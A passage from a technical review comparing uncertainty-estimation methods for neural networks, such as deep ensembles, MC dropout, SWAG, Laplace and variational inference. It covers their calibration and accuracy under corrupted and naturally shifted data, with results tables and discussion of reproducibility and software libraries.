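If a network starts with a poor mean, it can reduce its loss by raising the variance. This shrinks the correction to the mean, which then stays poor. Only some runs get stuck this way. Zhan and colleagues tried a modified loss in which the correction shrinks with σ instead of σ², and the spread between runs then fell steadily as the training set grew. Training for longer helped only partly, as did training ten networks and keeping the best on validation data.

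Bayes by Backprop was also unstable. On a dataset of protein structures with 200 training examples, its average CRPS was 2.50, with a standard deviation of 14.09 between runs, because a few runs diverged completely. With 500 examples the average was 0.45. The mean alone would rank the method last at 200 examples, but a single run would probably not have revealed the problem.

The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing a typical error of 40.4% to 10% takes about 16 runs, and reducing one of 93.6% takes about 88. A method whose single runs already vary by less than 10% needs no repeats for that precision. Zhan and colleagues therefore advise concentrating repeats where the scores vary most, which a few pilot runs can show.

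These figures overstate the problem for a typical image benchmark because every repeat used a new training set as well as new starting weights, whereas CIFAR-10 has a fixed training set. Zhan and colleagues also found no such peaks on four binary classification datasets scored with the Brier score. Their tests involved no dataset shift, though, and a score that is stable on familiar data may not be stable on shifted data.

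Repeating an ensemble experiment takes a lot of training, since five repeats of a five-member ensemble require 25 networks. A pool of trained networks helps because a tester can divide it into ensembles in different ways. Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks, enough for 25 separate ensembles of five but only one of 100, so their paper gives no spread for the largest ensembles.

### Uncertainty Baselines

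Few research groups have the resources to tune a dozen methods well, so papers often compare a carefully developed new method with hastily tuned old ones. Nado and colleagues point to several reviews in other areas of machine learning which found that a simpler method did best once properly tuned. Published code does not solve this, because experiments are organised differently in each paper and the code often lacks documentation or tests.

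*Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Nado and Tran, 2021) describes Uncertainty Baselines, a public collection of tuned implementations from Google and several universities. In 2021 the collection covered 19 methods and 9 tasks, with at least five metrics for each task. According to the paper, it replaced several earlier collections, including the code of Ovadia and colleagues.

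Each baseline in Google's *uncertainty-baselines* repository applies one method to one task. It combines a base model, a training dataset and a set of metrics, and a single Python file contains all the training and evaluation code. To test a new idea, a researcher can copy the file for the most similar method and change only the relevant part. The default settings reproduce the best known result, and the published results cover several random seeds. The plain CIFAR-10 script trains a wide residual network to 96.0% test accuracy, so a researcher whose own single network reaches only 93% can see that their reference point is too weak.

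The metrics include accuracy, calibration, selective prediction and prediction time per input. The shifted test sets for ImageNet include the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and a newly collected set of photographs.

The collection does not provide a complete ranking. It has 83 baselines, while a full grid of 19 methods and 9 tasks would have 171. The lists for CIFAR and ImageNet include dropout, VI, rank-1 networks and deep ensembles, but neither SWAG nor Laplace. For most tasks, Nado and colleagues refer to each method's own paper for the tuning details, so the searches may not have been equal. They left the method names out of their example ImageNet chart to discourage readers from drawing conclusions about which was best.

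Reproducing a result can also be difficult. Many scripts are written for Google's TPU chips, and as of October 2021, Nado and Tran had released the full tuning records and trained models only for the retinal task, though they promised more.

The collection appears to have had little recent development. A directory entry from spring 2025 for Google's *uncertainty-baselines* lists 122 open issues and a latest change on 29 April 2025. Google had not archived the repository at that point. The experiments may not have been re-run after that change, so a new user should first check that a script still reproduces its published score with current software.

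### Newer libraries

More recent packages are designed mainly to help users apply methods to their own models. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) presents a library built on PyTorch and Lightning. It includes methods from six families, trained models and standard benchmarks, and handles classification, segmentation and regression. Its developers say that fitting every method into one system makes the library a lot of work to maintain and limits how many methods they can include. They have concentrated on computer vision.

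*Lightning UQ Box* (2024) has a similar aim and includes non-Bayesian methods. Its developers demonstrate it on three tasks and warn users against a false sense of security, because a method's reliability may depend on the dataset and task.

The package untangle came out of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, in which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented a broad range of methods on ImageNet and found that none separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They published their training logs with the code, so readers can inspect how each score was produced.

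The newest of these packages is probly, which Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, present together with a benchmark. They complain that existing implementations are scattered, often leave their settings undocumented and usually work with only one framework. Their package accepts models from PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax and divides the work into four stages:

1. Transform an existing model, for instance by adding dropout layers or copying it to form an ensemble.
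2. Represent its uncertainty, for instance as a set of sampled predictions.
3. Turn this representation into a number, such as entropy, or into a decision, such as abstaining.
4. Evaluate the result on a task.

The division lets a tester change one stage and keep the others. With the same ensemble, a tester can compare entropy with mutual information as the signal for abstaining, or use the same signal to compare an ensemble with dropout. In a comparison assembled from separate research codebases, the method and the signal often change at once. Hofman and colleagues also say that many earlier libraries require users to rewrite their model or training procedure, whereas probly can use a model trained with another package, such as Torch-Uncertainty.

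Shared code of this kind gives every method the same data preparation, base network and metric calculations. This prevents some errors that are hard to see in a results table, such as using two different formulas for the Brier score. Researchers must still choose which shift to test, which validation data to use, how many forward passes to allow each method and how many times to repeat each run. Hofman and colleagues average three runs in their ImageNet tests, which is enough to confirm a large gap between methods but not a small one.

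Default settings need the most caution. Ashukha and colleagues tuned the width of the Laplace Gaussian separately for each architecture on CIFAR-100, getting 0.022 for the wide residual network and 0.478 for the 110-layer residual network. Using the first value for the second network would have made the Gaussian about 20 times too narrow, and the predictions would have been almost the same as a single network's.

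## Results on artificially corrupted inputs

The 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for later tests on corrupted inputs. It covered seven methods: a single network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, variational inference (VI), a deep ensemble of ten networks, and last-layer versions of dropout and VI. The test data were MNIST digits rotated or shifted sideways, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 80 corrupted versions, advertising records with scrambled categories, newsgroup text, and bacterial genomes.

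Every method's probabilities got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on clean data did not carry over to shifted data. The deep ensemble had the best scores on most of the tests. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did even better on blurred images, but five networks gave most of the gain. Doubling the width of a single network gave no gain under medium or heavy corruption.

The appendix tables mostly support this account, but they contain exceptions that matter when choosing a method. The table below gives each method's median score over all the shifted versions of a dataset. Lower is better for every score.

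| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE | Criteo Brier | Criteo ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
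| VI | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| VI, last layer | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.396 | 0.127 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |

These medians combine results from mild and severe shifts, and the medians for two methods may come from different corruptions. The tables also don't include the variation between training runs, so small differences deserve little weight.

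### Ensembles and dropout on corrupted images

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble has by far the best median Brier score. Dropout's median expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.003 lower than the ensemble's, but that difference means little on a test set of 10,000 images. The ensemble is better calibrated on the harder versions, with an upper-quartile ECE of 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for the single network. Someone who expects only moderate corruption could therefore get calibration as good as an ensemble's from one dropout network, though with a worse Brier score.

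The ensemble also had better negative log-likelihood (NLL) on CIFAR-10. Its upper quartile was 1.54, compared with 1.63 for VI and about 1.68 for both dropout and temperature scaling. These values assume that the quartile labels were reversed, as they appear to be.

Dropout did less well on ImageNet, where its median ECE was less than half the single network's but its median Brier score and NLL were worse. Its Brier score was the second worst of the six methods, and its NLL was 3.05 against the single network's 2.91. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but on ImageNet this holds only for calibration. Dropout presumably distinguished the inputs less well, which hurt its scores more than better calibration helped them. A poorly chosen dropout rate could be part of the cause. The paper's main text excludes ImageNet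 from the automated search over settings, although the appendix lists a validation set for it.

The summary also understates how well last-layer dropout did. The paper describes both last-layer methods as worse than a single network on shifted images. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout had a better median than the single network on all three scores, while last-layer VI did worse on all three. Last-layer dropout also needs only one pass through most of the network.

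### Variational inference on digits and ad clicks

The methods ranked quite differently on MNIST. VI had the lowest accuracy on the clean test digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were rotated or moved sideways by a large amount. The methods differed little in accuracy, so VI's advantage came from its predicted probabilities.

The network design is relevant to this result, because Ovadia and colleagues gave every layer of their MNIST network a distribution over its weights, but only one layer in each residual branch of their CIFAR-10 network. It also matters that VI was the least confident method overall. They point out that its confident predictions were the most accurate, but a less confident method makes fewer of them. The Brier score is better evidence, since it would have penalised unnecessarily low confidence on easy digits.

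VI showed a similar but weaker pattern on CIFAR-10. Its lower-quartile Brier score was 0.250, slightly worse than the single network's 0.243, but its upper-quartile score of 0.604 was second only to the ensemble's 0.572. In both tests, VI started behind but degraded less as the images got worse. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get VI to work on ImageNet, and they warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not predict their ranking on other datasets.

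VI failed completely on the Criteo advertising data. Its Brier score was 0.512 at all three quartiles, so scrambling the categories made no difference. Users clicked in about a quarter of the records, so a network that gave "no click" a probability close to 1 for every record would have a Brier score of about 0.5 and an ECE of about 0.25. VI's Brier score and its ECE of 0.254 are close to these values, so the network had probably stopped using its inputs.

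On Criteo, the ensemble had the best Brier score until Ovadia and colleagues replaced more than about 60% of the categorical values, after which dropout did better. The ensemble stayed relatively reliable across most corruption levels, but its resolution, the ability to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones, fell faster than any other method's. Its median ECE was no better than the single network's.

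On these data, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores, NLL and ECE than the unscaled network at every quartile. This is probably because the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data, which would give a temperature below 1. Such a temperature makes every prediction more extreme, when predictions should be less extreme once the categories change.

### A rerun on a larger network

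Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the comparison at the highest corruption severity. They added BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, and averaged results over five random seeds. They trained a ResNet-18 for 75 epochs, whereas the 2019 study trained a ResNet-20 for 200. Despite the similar names, ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and ResNet-20 about 270,000.

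| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement, clean | Disagreement, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| MC dropout | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 |

The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same as the mutual information when all members count equally.

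The 2019 ranking held. Under severe corruption, dropout and the ensemble had the same accuracy within experimental error, so the ensemble's better NLL came from its probabilities. The ensemble also showed twice as much disagreement as dropout. On clean images it had been more accurate, 95.2% against 93.6%, so severe corruption removed its advantage in accuracy but not in calibration.

An ECE of 0.206 is still poor. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 78% and the single network's about 88%, while both were right less than 58% of the time. The single network and BatchEnsemble had a worse NLL than a uniform guess over ten classes, which would score 2.30.

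BatchEnsemble stayed close to the single network on every score. To see why, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small four-member versions on MNIST and compared the members directly. BatchEnsemble's members gave nearly the same answers on clean, shifted and unfamiliar inputs, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction. The members of a deep ensemble differed in both respects. Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach form a vanishingly small part of those a deep ensemble can reach. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a small set of weights could still contain very different functions.

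The original work on BatchEnsemble reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale, because that work used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. They did not repeat the experiments at that scale, so their result applies to modest networks with short training.

### Temperature scaling on CIFAR-100-C

*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2026) introduced a method (TRL) that samples changes to one trained network's weights, mainly along 30 directions in which the loss curves steeply. David tested it on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to photographs in 100 classes. The test covered 19 corruption types and three separately trained ResNet-18 networks, and compared TRL with dropout and an ensemble of five. As a control, he fitted one temperature to each single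 network on clean validation images and kept it fixed for all the corrupted ones.

| Severity | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature scaling | 62.1% | 1.534 | 0.057 | 0.509 |
| | MC dropout | 62.4% | 1.554 | 0.094 | 0.511 |
| | TRL | 62.3% | 1.540 | 0.047 | 0.506 |
| | Deep ensemble | 66.3% | 1.358 | 0.045 | 0.457 |
| 3 | Temperature scaling | 47.7% | 2.304 | 0.109 | 0.683 |
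| | MC dropout | 48.2% | 2.423 | 0.162 | 0.696 |
| | TRL | 48.0% | 2.352 | 0.108 | 0.679 |
| | Deep ensemble | 51.7% | 2.183 | 0.105 | 0.639 |
| 5 | Temperature scaling | 31.4% | 3.399 | 0.196 | 0.883 |
| | MC dropout | 31.7% | 3.785 | 0.268 | 0.920 |
| | TRL | 31.5% | 3.589 | 0.209 | 0.886 |
| | Deep ensemble | 34.4% | 3.429 | 0.201 | 0.859 |

At severity 5, temperature scaling and the ensemble differed in NLL and ECE by no more than the spread between runs. The ensemble was still three percentage points more accurate and had a better Brier score. In the 2019 study, however, temperature scaling did much worse than the ensemble on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the network and the ensemble size, and their results do not show which of these differences matters.

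The comparison with an unscaled ensemble is probably fair. The ensemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was only 0.017, so a temperature fitted to those images would have changed its predictions very little. The single network's correction was large (a temperature of about 1.4) and happened to suit the corrupted images too. However, with an ECE of about 0.2 at severity 5, a user could not judge from either method's confidence how far accuracy had fallen.

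On ECE and NLL, TRL also did no better than temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter. Averaged over all corruptions, both had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.172 for dropout and 0.234 for the unscaled network. Temperature scaling had a lower NLL than TRL for all three networks, as David stresses. TRL's improvement over the unscaled network is therefore not good evidence for sampling weights from an approximate posterior.

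### SWAG on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues did not test SWAG or the Laplace approximation. Later papers have tested them on the same corrupted images, and the results range from better than an ensemble to no effect.

*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) tests approximate Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The method it proposes applies the Laplace approximation to a selected subset of the network's weights and keeps the rest fixed.

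| Method | Error, level 1 | NLL, level 1 | ECE, level 1 | Error, level 2 | NLL, level 2 | ECE, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 16% | 0.96 | 0.12 | 22% | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout | 16% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 22% | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| SWAG | 17% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 22% | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 17% | 1.03 | 0.13 | 23% | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Laplace, random weights | 16% | 0.91 | 0.11 | 22% | 1.29 | 0.16 |
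| Laplace, selected weights | 17% | 0.51 | 0.03 | 23% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Deep ensemble | 13% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 19% | 0.80 | 0.07 |

SWAG helped here about as much as dropout did, and far less than an ensemble. It did much better in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, by Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024). They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with SWAG, dropout, last-layer Laplace, two older forms of VI, and IVON, their own form of VI. SWAG notably outperformed IVON at high severities, although IVON was ahead at low ones. The result at high severities is more credible as evidence for SWAG because it goes against the paper's own method.

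In David's test on CIFAR-100-C, SWAG performed almost the same as the single network, with an average ECE of 0.234 for both and an NLL of 2.774 against 2.776. However, he used the diagonal version, which treats the weights as independent, and collected its statistics in a short extra training run from a finished network. Maddox and colleagues had found that the diagonal version generally gives worse likelihoods than full SWAG. If the weights barely moved during the extra run, the Gaussian would be very narrow and networks sampled from it would make nearly identical predictions. The result is therefore weak evidence of what SWAG can do, but it suggests that the setup matters.

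MultiSWAG, which runs SWAG from several starts, gives the strongest results. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov repeated the 2019 test on CIFAR-10 corruptions with ten training runs for each method. MultiSWAG had a better NLL than a deep ensemble, especially at the higher severities, and a better ECE only at those severities. It drew 20 samples from each of the ten Gaussians, so it used 200 forward passes per image, while the ensemble used ten.

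MultiSWAG's weaker calibration on mild corruptions is consistent with Seligmann and colleagues' finding that it was underconfident on CIFAR-10. Some of its lead under heavy corruption may therefore come from lower confidence overall rather than from identifying which images are hard. Tuning the temperature of both methods on clean images would help distinguish these explanations.

### Laplace on corrupted images

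The Laplace approximation gives the most contradictory results of any method in this group. In the table from *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, the diagonal version made a single network slightly worse, while the version with selected weights matched a deep ensemble on NLL and ECE. Selecting the weights at random lost nearly all of the benefit, so the choice of weights matters. The ensemble still made fewer errors and had a better Brier score at level 1 (0.19 against 0.24). The comparison does not include a temperature-scaled network, so given David's results, we cannot tell how much of the improvement a single temperature would have given.

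In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), last-layer Laplace applied to a single network had a better log-likelihood on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than a deep ensemble, and a lower ECE when the corruption was severe. It beat the plain single network on log-likelihood and Brier score only at the higher severities. The paper's mixture method, which fits a Laplace approximation around each of several networks, did best overall. Like MultiSWAG, it had a worse ECE than the ensemble on mild corruptions, where it was slightly underconfident, and a better one on severe corruptions.

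On clean CIFAR-100 images, however, David found that last-layer Laplace did much worse than a single network with no uncertainty method. Its ECE was 0.262 or 0.368, depending on how he computed the predictions, against 0.096 for the single network. The Gaussian was far too wide when he set the prior by marginal likelihood. When he chose the prior by validation NLL instead, the search selected the narrowest Gaussian it allowed, which gave almost the same predictions as the single network.

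David's set-up may have put the method at a disadvantage. He computed the curvature on 5,000 of the 45,000 training images and did not scale it up, so the data constrained the weights about a ninth as much as they should have. David acknowledges that changing the prior does not correct this. Shen and colleagues, who used a fixed prior, found that last-layer Laplace did no harm but helped little. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it had an NLL of 0.284, against 0.288 for the single network.

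The Laplace approximation's score on corrupted images is hard to interpret without its score on clean ones, because an overly wide Gaussian posterior makes predictions less confident, which can look like robustness.

### Variational inference on larger networks

In 2019 the main complaint about VI was that it did not work on large networks. Shen and colleagues have largely answered it with IVON. They used IVON to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, as well as language models with the GPT-2 architecture and up to 773 million weights. The largest language model reached a validation perplexity of 12.6 with IVON, against 13.0 with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so lower is better.

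| ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The third row is a control that uses a single network with the mean weights, without averaging predictions. This network achieves about two thirds of IVON's improvement in NLL over gradient descent, so that share came from better training. Averaging predictions accounts for most of the improvement in ECE.

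The resources needed to train with IVON depend on the implementation. Shen and colleagues report needing nearly the same as for AdamW. Seligmann and colleagues, who no longer had exact figures for CIFAR-10, estimate that IVON takes about three times as long as training an ordinary network, and Bayes by Backprop about five times as long. They could not use faster low-precision arithmetic with their VI methods, whereas Shen and colleagues later showed stable training of GPT-2 in a 16-bit format. In both implementations, getting the full benefit still requires many forward passes at test time.

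IVON also does not work well with batch normalisation, and the ImageNet network above uses a different kind of normalisation layer for this or a related reason. It is sensitive to the initial curvature estimate, which sets the Gaussians' initial width. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, an initial value of 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy, 0.002 gave 44% with huge variation between runs, and 0.001 gave 10%, which is no better than guessing.

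None of these large-scale results involves shifted data. The paper's corrupted images are from CIFAR-10 only, and on those IVON had the best results at low severities but fell behind SWAG at high ones. In 2019, by contrast, VI had poor results on clean digits and the best ones after large rotations. VI can now be trained on large networks, but IVON has not shown the strength under large shifts that made VI look promising in 2019.

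### Text, genomes and house numbers

In the remaining 2019 tests, Ovadia and colleagues mixed inputs from familiar and unknown classes, counted every answer on an unknown one as wrong, and plotted accuracy above each confidence threshold. For newsgroup text they used an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, which classified 95.5% of the familiar test messages correctly. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on messages from the ten unknown topics, and its confident answers were by far the most accurate. Temperature scaling barely raised the entropy on those messages. Both last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the single network.

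The ensemble also came first on bacterial genomes, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling, but fewer than 65% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. That figure depends partly on how many unknown bacteria were in the mixture, but it still means that a confidence of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance of being correct.

Later tests on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, gave mostly similar results for ensembles. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.924 for the ensemble and 0.893 for the single network. Dropout scored 0.884, below the single network, despite its clear gains on corrupted images. Shen and colleagues report scores of about 0.89 for IVON and SWAG and 0.867 for a single network, but their table does not include ensembles.

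Last-layer Laplace is the exception. In David's experiments on CIFAR-100, the version with an ECE of 0.368 on clean images had the highest AUROC on SVHN, 0.903 against 0.862 for the ensemble. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so the excessive width of the Gaussian did not lower its score. This network would be a good choice for flagging out-of-distribution images, but its confidence would be a very poor estimate of how likely its answers are to be right.

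## Results on naturally shifted images and text

A ranking of methods on corrupted images may not hold under natural shift, where background, lighting and content can change at once. In the 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, ensembles again performed best on natural image shifts but brought almost no improvement on text. In tests on eye scans, the best method depended on the type of shift.

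### Six tasks from WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues used six WILDS tasks and four kinds of network:

- iWildCam (182 animal species) and RxRx1 (1,139 genetic treatments of cells): ResNet-50
- FMoW (62 types of land use): DenseNet-121
- PovertyMap (wealth of an area): ResNet-18
- CivilComments (toxic comments) and Amazon (star ratings): DistilBERT, a small pretrained language network

Only the PovertyMap network started from random weights. The other five tasks used pretrained networks that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the new data. All members of an ensemble for these five tasks therefore started from the same weights, except in the last layers.

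The study compared a single network, dropout, SWAG, Laplace, Bayes by Backprop, Rank-1 VI, IVON and Stein variational gradient descent. Most also had an ensembled version that pooled several training runs, usually five. On the fine-tuned networks, Laplace, Bayes by Backprop, Rank-1 VI and IVON treated only the last layer as uncertain. The study had no temperature-scaled control.

The error bars for the ensembles are too narrow. For most tasks, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks per method and left out a different one each time to form ensembles of five. Any two of these ensembles share four members, so they vary less than independently trained ensembles would.

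### Wildlife, land use and cells

The table gives results on the shifted images. F1 is the macro F1 score, and FMoW accuracy is each method's accuracy in the region where it did worst. A negative signed ECE means the model is overconfident.

| Method | iWildCam F1 | iWildCam signed ECE | FMoW accuracy | FMoW signed ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.0 | −0.140 | 31.0% | −0.526 | 8.3% | −0.262 |
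| MC dropout | 27.4 | −0.138 | 30.7% | −0.520 | 8.3% | −0.288 |
| SWAG | 30.2 | −0.117 | 30.8% | −0.500 | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| Laplace | 27.0 | −0.052 | 21.2% | −0.590 | 1.0% | −0.099 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 28.2 | −0.093 | 30.6% | −0.448 | 3.8% | −0.045 |
| IVON | 26.5 | −0.084 | 30.0% | −0.514 | 0.3% | −0.009 |
| Deep ensemble | 31.2 | −0.015 | 34.2% | −0.271 | 12.2% | −0.061 |
| Ensemble of dropout | 31.6 | −0.008 | 35.3% | −0.253 | 12.1% | −0.073 |
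| Ensemble of SWAG | 33.7 | −0.033 | 33.8% | −0.270 | 12.6% | −0.078 |
| Ensemble of Laplace | 30.4 | +0.046 | 30.1% | −0.123 | – | – |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 31.2 | −0.012 | 33.9% | −0.233 | – | – |
| Ensemble of IVON | 29.9 | +0.011 | 34.1% | −0.241 | – | – |

Wherever the table has both single and ensembled versions of a method, the ensembled one was more accurate. A plain deep ensemble gave most of the gain, and adding dropout or SWAG to its members gave only a little more. An ensemble of image networks can therefore help even when all its members come from one pretrained network.

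The ensembles were still far from reliable. In the worst FMoW region, the deep ensemble had an average confidence of about 61% but an accuracy of 34%, compared with about 84% and 31% for the single network. The ensemble's NLL there was 3.45, while the single network's was 5.44, worse than the 4.13 of a uniform guess over 62 classes.

Laplace was the least overconfident single-mode method on iWildCam, but its probabilities were slightly worse overall than the single network's, as measured by NLL (1.57 against 1.51). On the satellite images (FMoW) and cell images (RxRx1), it was much less accurate than the single network. Seligmann and colleagues attribute this to the approximation itself, because drawing more samples helped only a little. That fits FMoW, where even 1,000 samples raised accuracy only to 24.3%. On RxRx1, however, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 raised accuracy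 from 1.0% to 6.1%, so most of the loss there came from using too few samples.

The variational methods had low accuracy on RxRx1. IVON had an accuracy of 0.3%, and its signed ECE was close to zero because its confidence was also very low. Bayes by Backprop was better calibrated than a deep ensemble but had less than a third of its accuracy. Changing the width of the prior and the weight on the KL term raised Bayes by Backprop's accuracy to at most 4.6%.

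The RxRx1 results deserve less weight than the others because the base network was weak. The single network reached 8.3% accuracy on shifted cell images, whereas Koh and colleagues' ordinary network reached 29.9%. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not competitive with the WILDS leaderboard here. A better-trained network might have ranked the methods differently.

Their iWildCam figures for familiar cameras also need caution, because they probably contain an error. The F1 is 46.0 for the single network and 30.8 for the deep ensemble, which would mean ensembling greatly lowered performance on unshifted data. But most of the ensemble figures for familiar cameras in that table nearly match those for new cameras.

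On PovertyMap, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.487 for a single network and 0.520 for a deep ensemble. This difference is much smaller than the confidence intervals, which are about ±0.075. To measure calibration, Seligmann and colleagues checked how often the true value fell inside each model's predicted intervals. On average, coverage was 38 percentage points too low for the single network, 28 for the deep ensemble and 21 for Rank-1 VI.

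Much of that shortfall came from the standard deviation of the noise, which Seligmann and colleagues fixed at 0.1 for all the methods. The single network's typical error on the shifted images was about 0.52, so the intervals were too narrow, and any method that widens them will look better calibrated.

### When averaging lowers confidence too far

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembling a method usually makes it less confident but does not always improve its calibration. On FMoW, the ensemble members were so overconfident that lowering confidence could only improve calibration. On iWildCam, Laplace was only mildly overconfident, and ensembling it produced an underconfident model with nearly the same calibration error (ECE). The ensemble was still the better model because it improved NLL from 1.57 to 1.20.

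The effect is clearest in their additional CIFAR-10 tests, for which they trained the networks from scratch. The table compares results on clean images with results on the most severely corrupted ones.

| Method | Signed ECE, clean | NLL, clean | Signed ECE, severity 5 | NLL, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.045 | 0.296 | −0.217 | 1.494 |
| SWAG | +0.042 | 0.250 | −0.012 | 0.927 |
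| Deep ensemble | +0.003 | 0.174 | −0.075 | 0.937 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | +0.099 | 0.258 | +0.082 | 0.841 |

SWAG was almost perfectly calibrated on the most corrupted images but underconfident on clean ones. Ensembling lowered its confidence further. On clean images, the SWAG ensemble was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 84%. Its NLL was worse than the deep ensemble's on clean images and at severities 1 and 3, and better only at severity 5. A user who expects mostly clean or mildly corrupted images would be better off with the deep ensemble.

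Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples from the posterior itself but takes a great deal of computation. They used HMC predictions that another group had published for CIFAR-10 and compared them using the total variation distance, which is 0 when two predictive distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

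At severity 5, the distance from HMC was 0.390 for a single network, 0.310 for a deep ensemble and 0.277 for both SWAG and dropout. Single-mode approximations can therefore be closer to the Bayesian prediction than a deep ensemble is. The ensembled versions of SWAG and IVON were closest, at 0.228 and 0.224.

However, HMC predicted poorly on these images. Its accuracy was 59.2%, against 68.9% for the single network and 73.3% for the deep ensemble, and its NLL was worse than the ensemble's. Closeness to HMC therefore measures how well a method approximates the posterior, but it is a poor measure of how useful the method's predictions are under shift. Critics also doubt that these HMC samples represent the posterior well, because separate sampling runs gave inconsistent results.

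### The exception: fine-tuned text classifiers

On the two text tasks, ensembling ordinary networks had almost no effect, and Bayes by Backprop was far more accurate than a deep ensemble. In the table, all CivilComments scores are for the group of comments on which each method did worst. Amazon accuracy is for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, while signed ECE and NLL are calculated over all the shifted reviews.

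| Method | CivilComments accuracy | Signed ECE | NLL | Amazon accuracy | Signed ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | −0.353 | 1.455 | 45.3% | −0.067 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | −0.349 | 1.416 | 45.3% | −0.058 | 0.800 |
| MC dropout | 32.6% | −0.417 | 1.391 | 44.7% | −0.019 | 0.789 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | −0.184 | 0.872 | 43.6% | +0.031 | 0.840 |
| IVON | 48.0% | −0.421 | 2.198 | 45.8% | −0.053 | 0.794 |
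| Bayes by Backprop | 53.7% | −0.361 | 2.192 | 52.7% | −0.154 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 52.5% | −0.338 | 1.801 | 53.3% | −0.105 | 0.748 |

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because fine-tuning starts the members close together, so they converge to the same solution. They did not measure the distance between the members, but the NLL scores support part of this explanation. Averaging improves NLL only to the extent that the members differ in the probability they give the true answer. A deep ensemble improved NLL over the single network by 0.04 on CivilComments and 0.015 on Amazon, compared with 0.45 on iWildCam and 1.99 in the worst FMoW region. The members of each text ensemble must have made nearly identical predictions.

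The iWildCam and FMoW ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights and improved a good deal, so a shared starting point cannot fully explain the failure on the text tasks. Training on the text was not much shorter either, with 84,000 weight updates on CivilComments and 97,000 on iWildCam. Seligmann and colleagues think the task and the type of network are the most likely causes, but they caution that both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that network.

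On the Amazon dataset, ensembling Bayes by Backprop reduced its overconfidence by about a third and gave it the best NLL of any method. The members of this ensemble evidently differed more from one another than those of the ordinary ensemble.

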